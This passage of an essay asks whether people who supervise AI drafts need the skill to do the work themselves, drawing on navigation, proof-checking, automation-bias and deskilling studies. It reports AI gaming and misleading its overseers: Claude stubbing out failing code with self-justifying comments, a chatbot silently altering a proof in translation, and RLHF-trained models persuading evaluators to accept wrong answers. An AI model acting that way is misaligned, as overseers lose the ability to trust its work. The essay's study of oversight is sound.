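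Open surgery is the comparison that most favours keeping the skill. Surgeons now remove most gallbladders through small cuts, with the help of a camera. In a small share of these operations, bleeding or scar tissue makes it unsafe to go on, and the surgeon has to open the abdomen. The patient is already under anaesthetic, so there is no time for anyone to retrain. As keyhole surgery spreads, trainees see fewer open operations, and those that remain tend to be the difficult ones, which is an example of Bainbridge's irony. Even so, a hospital may only need a colleague with the skill who can come at once. And a surgeon who works through small cuts is still operating herself, with different tools, whereas the appeals officer has handed over the decision.

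### Where the comparison with navigation fails

A ship has an actual position, and a second instrument can give evidence of it. Some reserved decisions are similar. A scan either shows a tumour or does not, and a biopsy may settle it. In the man's appeal, how far he can walk is a fact, even if the file leaves it uncertain. But how much a weekly fall should count in deciding whether he "can" walk that far is a matter of judgement, as is the right length of a burglar's sentence. Two careful panels could disagree about either without getting any facts wrong. So if the officer disagrees with the draft, she may have found an error or only a second reasonable answer.

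Navigators also find out about their mistakes without anyone having to check, because a ship whose position was wrong sooner or later fails to find the harbour. An officer who wrongly rejects an appeal may never find out, because the file looks like any other unless the person appeals again.

If a navigator's noon sight agrees with the satellite position, the receiver was probably working properly in the hours around noon as well, because a ship moves continuously and a receiver that works at noon usually works at one o'clock. Appeals are separate cases, so an officer who decides one by hand and agrees with the machine's draft has learned almost nothing about the draft for the next one.

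The size of a disagreement also matters. A sextant's disagreement with GPS is measured in miles, so a navigator can ignore a difference of two miles and act on one of 20. A decision to allow or refuse an appeal has no such scale. Suppose the officer, working without seeing the machine's drafts, would decide 80% of cases correctly, and her mistakes were unrelated to the machine's. Over 1,000 appeals, she would disagree with 24 of the 30 wrong drafts, but also with 194 of the 970 right ones. If she overrode the machine every time they disagreed, the number of correct decisions would fall from 970 to 800. If she sent all 218 disagreements to the panel, the members would need 436 hours instead of the 100 they have, and she would have spent 2,000 hours reaching her own answers. A less accurate instrument can still raise useful doubts, but doing so takes a lot of work when the better one is right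 97% of the time. She could reduce the panel's work by recording how sure she was and escalating only the cases where she felt certain. Her confidence would then be a rough substitute for the size of the disagreement.

Deciding a case by hand is a useful check on the machine only if the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's. A sextant is less accurate than GPS, but it can serve as a check because its readings don't depend on the satellites. A judge or an officer who reads 980 of the machine's drafts a month may lose that independence, because the drafts become her idea of a normal decision. If the machine gives too little weight to every relative's diary, she will come to think that diaries deserve little weight, and when she decides a case by hand she will repeat the error and find that she agrees with the machine. Her judgment is then both worse than the machine's and dependent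 on it, so her agreement adds as little as that of the blind follower whom Goldman describes.

### What each side can take from the analogy

Celestial navigation offers two arguments for requiring deciders to have first-order expertise. The most dangerous failures give no alarm, so a person can notice them only by comparing the display with another source. The skill also needs regular practice, as the Navy orders on every ocean crossing, since Leclerc and Obeng's seafarers suggest that people may be unwilling to use a skill they are certified in. But the analogy supports a more modest requirement than many advocates of first-order expertise want. Nobody expects a navigator to match GPS with a sextant, or to steer by the stars when the two differ by a mile. Similarly, an officer might need only enough skill to doubt a draft for good reasons, with a panel to settle the matter. She would need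 to practise on files before reading the drafts, so that she judges each case independently of the machine.

Those who think supervision is enough can point out that thousands of ships a day lose or doubt their satellite positions, and almost all of them arrive. Their crews rely mostly on radar, depth soundings and common sense about speed, and other machines may soon take over more of the task. They can add that one academy never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and that this was enough to help the Navy begin again, which suggests that an institution can hold expertise for its members. But navigation, calculators and compilers offer little comfort about decisions without a checkable answer, because people lost those skills painlessly when somebody could see whether the new method worked.

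The Navy could also reverse its decision unusually easily. The stars' positions barely change from one generation to the next, so the Academy could assign its midshipmen work from the fifteenth edition of a standard textbook, whose methods were still correct. Benefits law changes every few years, as do the tribunal rulings that interpret it. An agency that stopped deciding appeals by hand for a decade and then wanted to resume would find that its old training manuals described a benefit that no longer existed.

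## Whether a wrong answer can be recognised without the skill to produce a right one

Some errors take no skill to notice, like a container ship's reported speed of 100 knots. How well the appeals officer can recognise wrong answers she could not have corrected depends on what she can compare them with, which varies greatly between tasks.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. She can divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If a machine gives her 83 and 97, she needs only one multiplication to confirm the answer. Many tasks are like this, in that finding an answer means searching through many possibilities and checking it means testing one.

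Rejecting a wrong answer can be even easier. If the machine offers 83 and 95, the last digits show that the answer is wrong, because 3 times 5 ends in a 5. One flaw is enough to reject an answer, but an answer can be wrong even if the checker finds no flaw. For example, 73 and 97 also pass the last-digit test, but they multiply to 7,081, which is the wrong product.

The advantage of checking an answer over finding one shrinks when the answer is that something does not exist. If the machine reports that no two numbers meet the conditions, the person checking it may have to repeat the whole search. In an appeal, a reviewer can quickly check a draft that cites a fall recorded in the wife's diary on 3 March, but must read the entire file to check a draft that finds no evidence of frequent falls.

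### What the decider can compare an answer with

Tasks fall roughly into three groups according to the check available.

| Check available | Examples | What the check can show | What is left to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | Formal proofs, software tests, deadlines | Whether the output meets a stated condition | Whether it is the right condition |
| Outcome that arrives later | Forecasts, some diagnoses | How often the machine has been right | The present case, before the outcome is known |
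| Another person's judgement | Whether a witness is credible, whether a sentence is proportionate | Whether other people agree | Whether they are right |

Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, sort tasks by whether the person who receives the work must audit the output, the process behind it, both or neither. When checking the output is enough, they think the person can give up some knowledge of how to do the work. When both need auditing, as in data analysis, the person needs expertise. They give the example of a program that simulates a market, which may run without errors even though the machine has misunderstood how the market sets its prices. Appeals also require auditing both, because a draft decision can reach the right result for a bad reason.

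Doshi and Moore also hold that auditing a task requires existing knowledge and skill in it. This seems to conflict with their own category of work that a person can verify from the output alone, and the multiplication above is a counterexample. But the claim is plausible for the tasks in the bottom row of the table.

Later outcomes help the decider judge the machine, but they usually come too late for the case in front of her, and she may see them for only some cases. If a judge follows a machine's recommendation to release 70 defendants before trial and detain 30, she will learn how many of the 70 failed to return to court, but never how many of the 30 would have returned. Her records would look the same whether the machine was wrong about 20 of the 30 or none. Diagnosis has a milder version of this problem, since a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered without it.

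### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics offers the best mechanical check of an answer. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the company set the model about 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Someone who could neither find nor follow such a proof can still know that it holds.

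She knows that the formal statement is true, but she or someone else still has to judge whether it matches what the mathematicians meant. For example, in Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A careless translator could therefore "prove" that subtracting one number from another never gives a negative result. The computer would accept the proof, and only a person who knew how Lean handles subtraction would see that the theorem was not the intended one.

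Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the written proof can also differ from the one the computer checked. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change, and the code passed the check. Someone who relied on that check would have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

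Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company had announced the proof, with a Lean version, a month before the 722 manuscripts. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five, so the computer confirmed a weaker statement than the one in the paper. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

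To illustrate the mismatch, they told a chatbot that they suspected a particular lemma had been mistranslated and asked it to find discrepancies. The chatbot pointed out the extra derivative in three minutes and 24 seconds, and they could then compare the two passages themselves. The machine did the searching, as in the factoring example, but they had to understand the paper to know which lemma to ask about.

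Without a mechanical check, mathematicians have to look for errors by reading the proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problems in an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or repairable, and worries mainly about the majority that have no Lean proof.

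In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after comments from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, and that experts had found one attempt it had been confident about to be wrong.

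A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or worth having. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Scientific American describes an earlier result by OpenAI's model Astra that was less original than it first looked, because its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the 2019 paper was among the mathematicians who explained the step.

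A mechanical check changes which skill a decider needs. A number theorist may be able to read a theorem in an hour that she could not prove in a career, and Lean lets her rely on it once she has carefully read the statement and its definitions. That takes skill closer to interactional expertise than to first-order expertise, but much more than the general ability to audit. OpenAI's staff have taken on this role. In an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company says they helped to formalise the proofs and take responsibility for their correctness, although AI generated the arguments.

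### One engineer and a million tests

Software has a weaker mechanical check, the test suite, which runs a program on many inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, created Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 he supervised the translation of Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and that the translation took 11 days from the first line to the finished merge. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

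The change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them all, roughly a working year. Sumner relied instead on several checks. The most important was a test suite written in a language that did not depend on the translation, with more than 1.3 million assertions on one platform. He also assigned two other copies of Claude to look for faults in each piece of work, showing them only the changes, not the reasoning behind them. He read a lot of the code himself, comparing the old and new versions side by side, and when something went wrong he usually changed the instructions instead of the code.

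Someone who knew no Rust could have spotted some of the problems he caught. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that failed to compile with empty stand-ins and added long comments justifying its workarounds. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any change that needed a paragraph to defend it. Before merging, he checked that the tests were actually running, since skipped tests can't fail. An auditor who couldn't program could ask for the same check if she thought of it.

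The translation from Zig to Rust passed all the tests but still introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one line in Zig both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The closest Rust equivalent runs in the developers' version but is removed from the version that users receive, so the file was never added there. A reader who didn't know both languages well would have seen no difference between the two lines.

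The case strongly supports supervision, because one person took responsibility for far more work than he could have done or even read. But he had written the original program, and years earlier he had translated another one between languages by hand, so the case is weak evidence about supervisors without that background. The task was also unusually easy to check, since the old program already defined what the new one should do. The account comes from an employee of Anthropic, which sells Claude. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined his own copy of Claude Code, found evidence that it runs on the new version, which confirms that Anthropic shipped the translation but doesn't show how good it is.

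An agency could build something like a test suite from appeals that a panel has already decided. But each test would rely on the panel's judgement, so the machine could pass all of them by repeating the panel's mistakes.

### Research that only experts could grade

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work that no computer can mark. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and graphics processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the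 same failures.

Each agent had done all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and had written a paper with code that reproduced its results. Neither paper was obviously broken, but the judgement behind both was flawed. One agent tried a few signals that a model might contain, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper on that question, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The other agent drew its conclusions from behavioural traits that it appeared to have picked by hand.

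A supervisor with no knowledge of the field could have found reasons to reject both papers. Both exceeded the nine-page limit, and one had no charts in its main text, where the original paper had 15. She could also have used other machines as critics. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the same points as the human experts. But those reviews listed the damning flaws among many small ones without making clear which mattered most. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

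This result is only limited evidence that supervision works. Both papers were bad, so a critic that rejects everything would have scored perfectly, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. To learn whether a supervisor can recognise a wrong answer, researchers would also have to show her some right ones. The experts' verdicts are also open to bias, because the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to questions they had already answered.

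Independent experts do not always agree either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of these papers, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. If each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers and the other rejects half of those, then one eighth of all papers are accepted only by the first committee and another eighth only by the second, which makes a quarter in total.

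The benefits agency should run the same experiment. In the running example, a draft counts as right if it matches what a careful panel would decide. If two careful panels agreed on only 90% of appeals, a machine that matched one of them 97% of the time would have learned both the law and that panel's habits. The other panel would have approved some of the machine's 30 "wrong" drafts.

### Cognitive islands

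The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes the extreme case in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020). A cognitive island is a domain in which it takes expertise to recognise expertise. A domain is an island if non-experts have no test for expertise in it and it does not connect to another domain that has such a test. Car repair is not an island, because anyone can tell whether the car starts. Moral judgement and the appreciation of art are more plausible candidates.

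People who cannot judge work in one field can judge it indirectly if it has results in another field that they can test. A patient cannot judge a surgeon's reasoning about anatomy, but she can learn how many of the surgeon's patients survive. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, provides a similar test for part of mathematics. An outsider can now tell that a machine proves true theorems, but not which of them matter.

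Nguyen argues that people have some means of finding good advisers even in subjects where it takes expertise to recognise an expert, but that they risk falling into what he calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone with poor judgement picks bad experts because their views seem right to her. Their teaching makes her judgement worse, and she becomes surer that she chose well. Unlike a person who has merely received bad advice, she loses the means of noticing that the advice is bad.

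Only some of the judgments in a benefits appeal can be checked against outside evidence. Medical tests can help show how far a man can walk, and anyone can read the legislation behind the rule on appeals. There is very little outside evidence on how much weight his wife's diary should get. An officer who learned how to weigh a diary from the machine's drafts risks missing their errors, because she judges them by a standard they taught her. A panel that learned from the drafts runs the same risk. Goldman's criteria for choosing between experts help least with this kind of judgment, because an outsider has no track record to consult.

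### Are doing and judging the same skill?

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning make the stronger claim that producing and judging generally depend on the same skill. Their example is grammar, where writing a correct sentence takes the same knowledge as recognising one. If this is true in general, people who do a task badly also cannot see that they do it badly.

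"Unskilled and Unaware of It" (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) describes tests of humour, grammar and logic in which students also estimated how they had done compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Some of the weakest and strongest students on the grammar test later marked other people's answers. The weakest marked less accurately, and they did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better answers. Training in logic made weak students judge themselves more realistically.

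The best-known result, Kruger and Dunning's 1999 finding that the weakest students greatly overestimate themselves, is weaker than it looks. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile by definition. Suppose every student guessed that she was at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 52 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 87th percentile, would underestimate themselves by about 22. A graph of these results would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the weak students knew no less about their own ability than the strong ones. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a similar argument in 2002. They combined people's tendency to rate themselves above average with regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores on one measure to go with less extreme scores on any imperfectly related measure.

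Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested for the Dunning-Kruger effect in a way that avoids the statistical artefact. If less able people have less insight into their own ability, their guesses about themselves should be more scattered than those of able people. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), they reported no significant sign of this for intelligence among 929 people. But in 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths compared mathematical models of how people estimate their own scores, and concluded that poor performers are worse at telling whether an individual answer is right.

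The statistical criticism concerns people's estimates of themselves. It applies much less to the marking exercise, which is closer to an officer's job because she also judges somebody else's work. But the exercise involved only a few dozen students, and grammar is the task where one would most expect the two skills to coincide, since writing and marking a sentence both mean applying the same rules. In factoring, people can check an answer by multiplication even if they could not have found the factors. People can also laugh at jokes that they could not have written, and most readers understand many more words than they use. Kruger and Dunning give a good reason to worry about the diary and the doctor's letter, but not about a missing document or an impossible date.

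### Letting two machines argue

AI researchers have tried to help people judge answers beyond their ability through debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, so that the judge can follow the dispute even without being able to settle the question alone.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people a single round of arguments for competing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions and found that it did not help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters and longer exchanges about stories that the judges had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, against 74% after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

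Akbir Khan and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could quote the story, and a tool checked that their quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, presumably because the debater with the true answer could find more support in the story.

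Those judges could read well but lacked the story, whereas the officer has the whole file but lacks the skill to weigh it. A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which used weaker AI models as judges, suggests that this difference matters. Judges did better with a debate than when they answered alone if the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but results were mixed on tasks where everyone had the same information.

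*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, came closer to the officer's situation by using factual claims on which the judges already had opinions. The human judges, who held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, assessed these claims after questioning either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides. Debate raised accuracy by about ten percentage points over the single adviser, and helped people with mainstream views more than sceptics. Even so, the judges were right only about 70% of the time, compared with 97% for the officer's drafting machine.

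Critique is a simpler method, in which one machine lists the faults in another's work. OpenAI researchers trained such a critic for computer code and reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases where the errors had arisen naturally. Critics also invent faults, though people who worked with the critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone. But those people could read code, and a reviewer who could not would have trouble telling invented faults from real ones and would send both to the panel.

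The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave people different kinds of AI assistance in checking facts. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and level of confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the evidence it had found. This suggests giving the officer a machine that shows the doctor's letter and the diary side by side without adding its own assessment.

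### Questioning a better persuader

Supervision depends heavily on questioning, which fails if the machine can persuade the supervisor to accept a wrong answer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Since it outperformed expert persuaders, an officer cannot assume that she will recognise its technique and discount it.

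Some evidence suggests that a machine can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, though it could also use the same ability to persuade people of the truth. An earlier study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers, about as long as the officer has for an appeal. Training the model on human approval did not make it better at the tasks, but it made people accept wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems.

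In the running example, the officer ends the month with 985 correct decisions if she sends all 50 of the drafts she doubts to the panel. Suppose she first asks the machine to defend each one. If its defences mostly reassure her about sound drafts but not about wrong ones, she might drop 80% of her doubts about the 35 sound drafts and 20% of her doubts about the 15 wrong ones. The panel then receives 19 drafts and corrects 12, so she ends the month with 982 correct decisions, and the panel spends 38 hours instead of 100. But if the machine is equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, and she drops 80% of her doubts in both groups, the panel receives ten drafts and corrects three. She then ends the month with 973 correct decisions, and she is more confident than before.

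The two results differ in whether the machine's answers persuade her more often when they are true. A more eloquent machine makes that less likely if she judges the answers by how they sound. She is safer with questions whose answers she can check against the file, such as which page records the assessor's walking test. A second machine that argues the other side also helps, because each can win by exposing the other's weak points, and Khan and colleagues found that persuasive skill on both sides helped the judges. The risk is greatest when she asks a single fluent machine why it gave the letter so little weight. She would then do better to send the draft to the panel before asking the machine to defend it.

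## What experiments show about skill, error-catching and lost practice

People who want deciders to be able to do the work themselves rely on two testable claims. The first is that people who can do a task catch more of a machine's mistakes in it. The second is that people lose this ability when they stop doing the task, and never gain it if the machine does the task from the start. Most of the evidence comes from doctors and programmers, whose answers are easier to mark than a judgement about how much weight to give a doctor's letter.

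### Do people with more skill catch more errors?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision, as the appeals officer does.

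On average, people did better with the machine's help than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. When people outperformed the machine, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the machine outperformed people, the combination did worse than the machine alone by 0.54.

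One team's experiments show both patterns. They kept the interface, the pool of participants and the machine's accuracy the same and changed the task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who did barely better than chance at telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones made the machine's answers four percentage points less accurate. But people who were better than the machine at identifying birds raised its accuracy by 17 points.

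Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine on it. This is close to the argument that noticing errors in a draft takes the skill to write a correct one, but their data are averages that do not show which errors anyone caught. How good people were compared with the machine mattered, while the type of participant, such as doctors, students or online workers, made no significant difference.

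This helps the case for first-order expertise less than it first appears to. Even after ten years in the job, an officer who would decide 80% of appeals correctly by herself is less accurate than a machine that is right 97% of the time, as were the people who judged hotel reviews. The 2024 results suggest that, on average, her changes would make the machine's drafts worse.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that would draft an appeal decision. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the figures, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons,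 because few of the experiments had measured the AI alone.

The newer analysis weakens one of the earlier findings. AI improved people's results by a wide margin where the AI alone was stronger, but not where the people were stronger, so the 2024 gain from pairing skilled people with a weaker machine seems to have shrunk or disappeared. Online workers also benefited less from AI than other participants did, a difference the 2024 analysis did not find. Both results are exploratory, since experiments that recruit experts differ from the others in many ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

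A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone, according to the magazine Medical Economics. The magazine also reports that people often overrule algorithms they know to be more accurate than themselves, and that highly trained experts do this most. So expertise that helps a reviewer find wrong drafts may also lead her to reject sound ones, which can cancel the gain from catching errors.

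### Radiologists who were shown wrong suggestions

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in the advice given to radiologists to test whether they would catch them. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and rate on a standard scale how suspicious each one looked. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

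| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost identically. An agency that judged its officers by their results on sound drafts would learn very little about which officers could catch a wrong one. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to reach the correct rating, but they still missed it more than half the time. If the same rates applied to the officer's 30 wrong drafts, an experienced officer would correct about 14 and an inexperienced one about six, before counting any sound drafts they spoiled.

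The experienced radiologists were probably not just more inclined to overrule the machine, because they did no worse than the others when it was right.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, considers the study's design strong because it compares each radiologist with herself. But the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to an imaginary product. That product was wrong in 30% of the later cases, while the officer's machine is wrong in 3%, so she would see about 32 sound drafts for every wrong one and might be much less alert. The study also compared radiologists by experience, which is not the same as skill, and included only people who had learned to read mammograms.

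A smaller study found that experience gave fuller protection against the AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, once without AI and once with it. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false marks. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced ones stayed at 19.

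Each of these groups seems to have had only three people, so one unusually sceptical expert could have made a large difference. A false mark also differs from a wrong rating because it directs the reader to a particular spot she can inspect.

### Whether training in supervision protects people

An agency can't give a new officer 20 years of experience, but it could train her to be wary of the machine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

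Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers randomly chose half the doctors and put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of their six cases. The other half saw the original recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in then marked the answers, including the evidence given for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

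The doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of the errors, because the recommendations were sound in three of the second group's six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error.

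Participants did not have to read the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Diagnoses were right 62% of the time despite wrong advice, so the doctors were far from rubber-stamping it, although some of the correct diagnoses may have come from doctors who never looked at it.

The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by a machine's errors after a 20-hour course. It had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also does not test supervisory competence by itself, since every participant had a medical degree and therefore some first-order expertise. If anything, the result counts against the idea that combining supervisory competence with first-order expertise is enough. The sample was small, and the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 people enrolled, six more than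 appear in the results.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three cases. To help them check it, half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of the advice's accuracy in each case, based on the judgments of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

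The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. But the traffic light, like a second firm's system that checks the officer's drafts, took no extra medical knowledge to read. The traffic light may work less well outside a trial, because the three models are more likely to share the errors ChatGPT makes on its own than errors researchers planted.

### Losing a skill: the colonoscopy study

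A short experiment cannot show how months of relying on a machine affect a skill, so researchers have to follow people at work. Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, are convenient to study because their work has a standard measure of quality, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now mark suspected growths on the screen.

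Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the tool arrived. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

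Doctors working unaided found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of 648 later ones, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Detection fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could explain that difference. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

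The doctors were also much busier in the second period. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. A doctor in a hurry may withdraw the camera faster and see less, but the study has no data on withdrawal times. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers this an important gap. She also thinks the patients in the two periods probably differed in ways the adjustment did not capture, and doubts that the result applies to American endoscopists, whose target detection rate is 35%.

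One of the study's figures supports her doubts. In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved unaided before the tool arrived. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7% with such tools and 36.7% without. If the tool also helped in Poland, something else must have lowered detection in the second period. It could have been the new patients or the workload, or the doctors may have become worse even when using the tool. Budzyń and colleagues raise another possibility, that earlier trials made AI look better than it is because doctors who were used to it had become worse without it.

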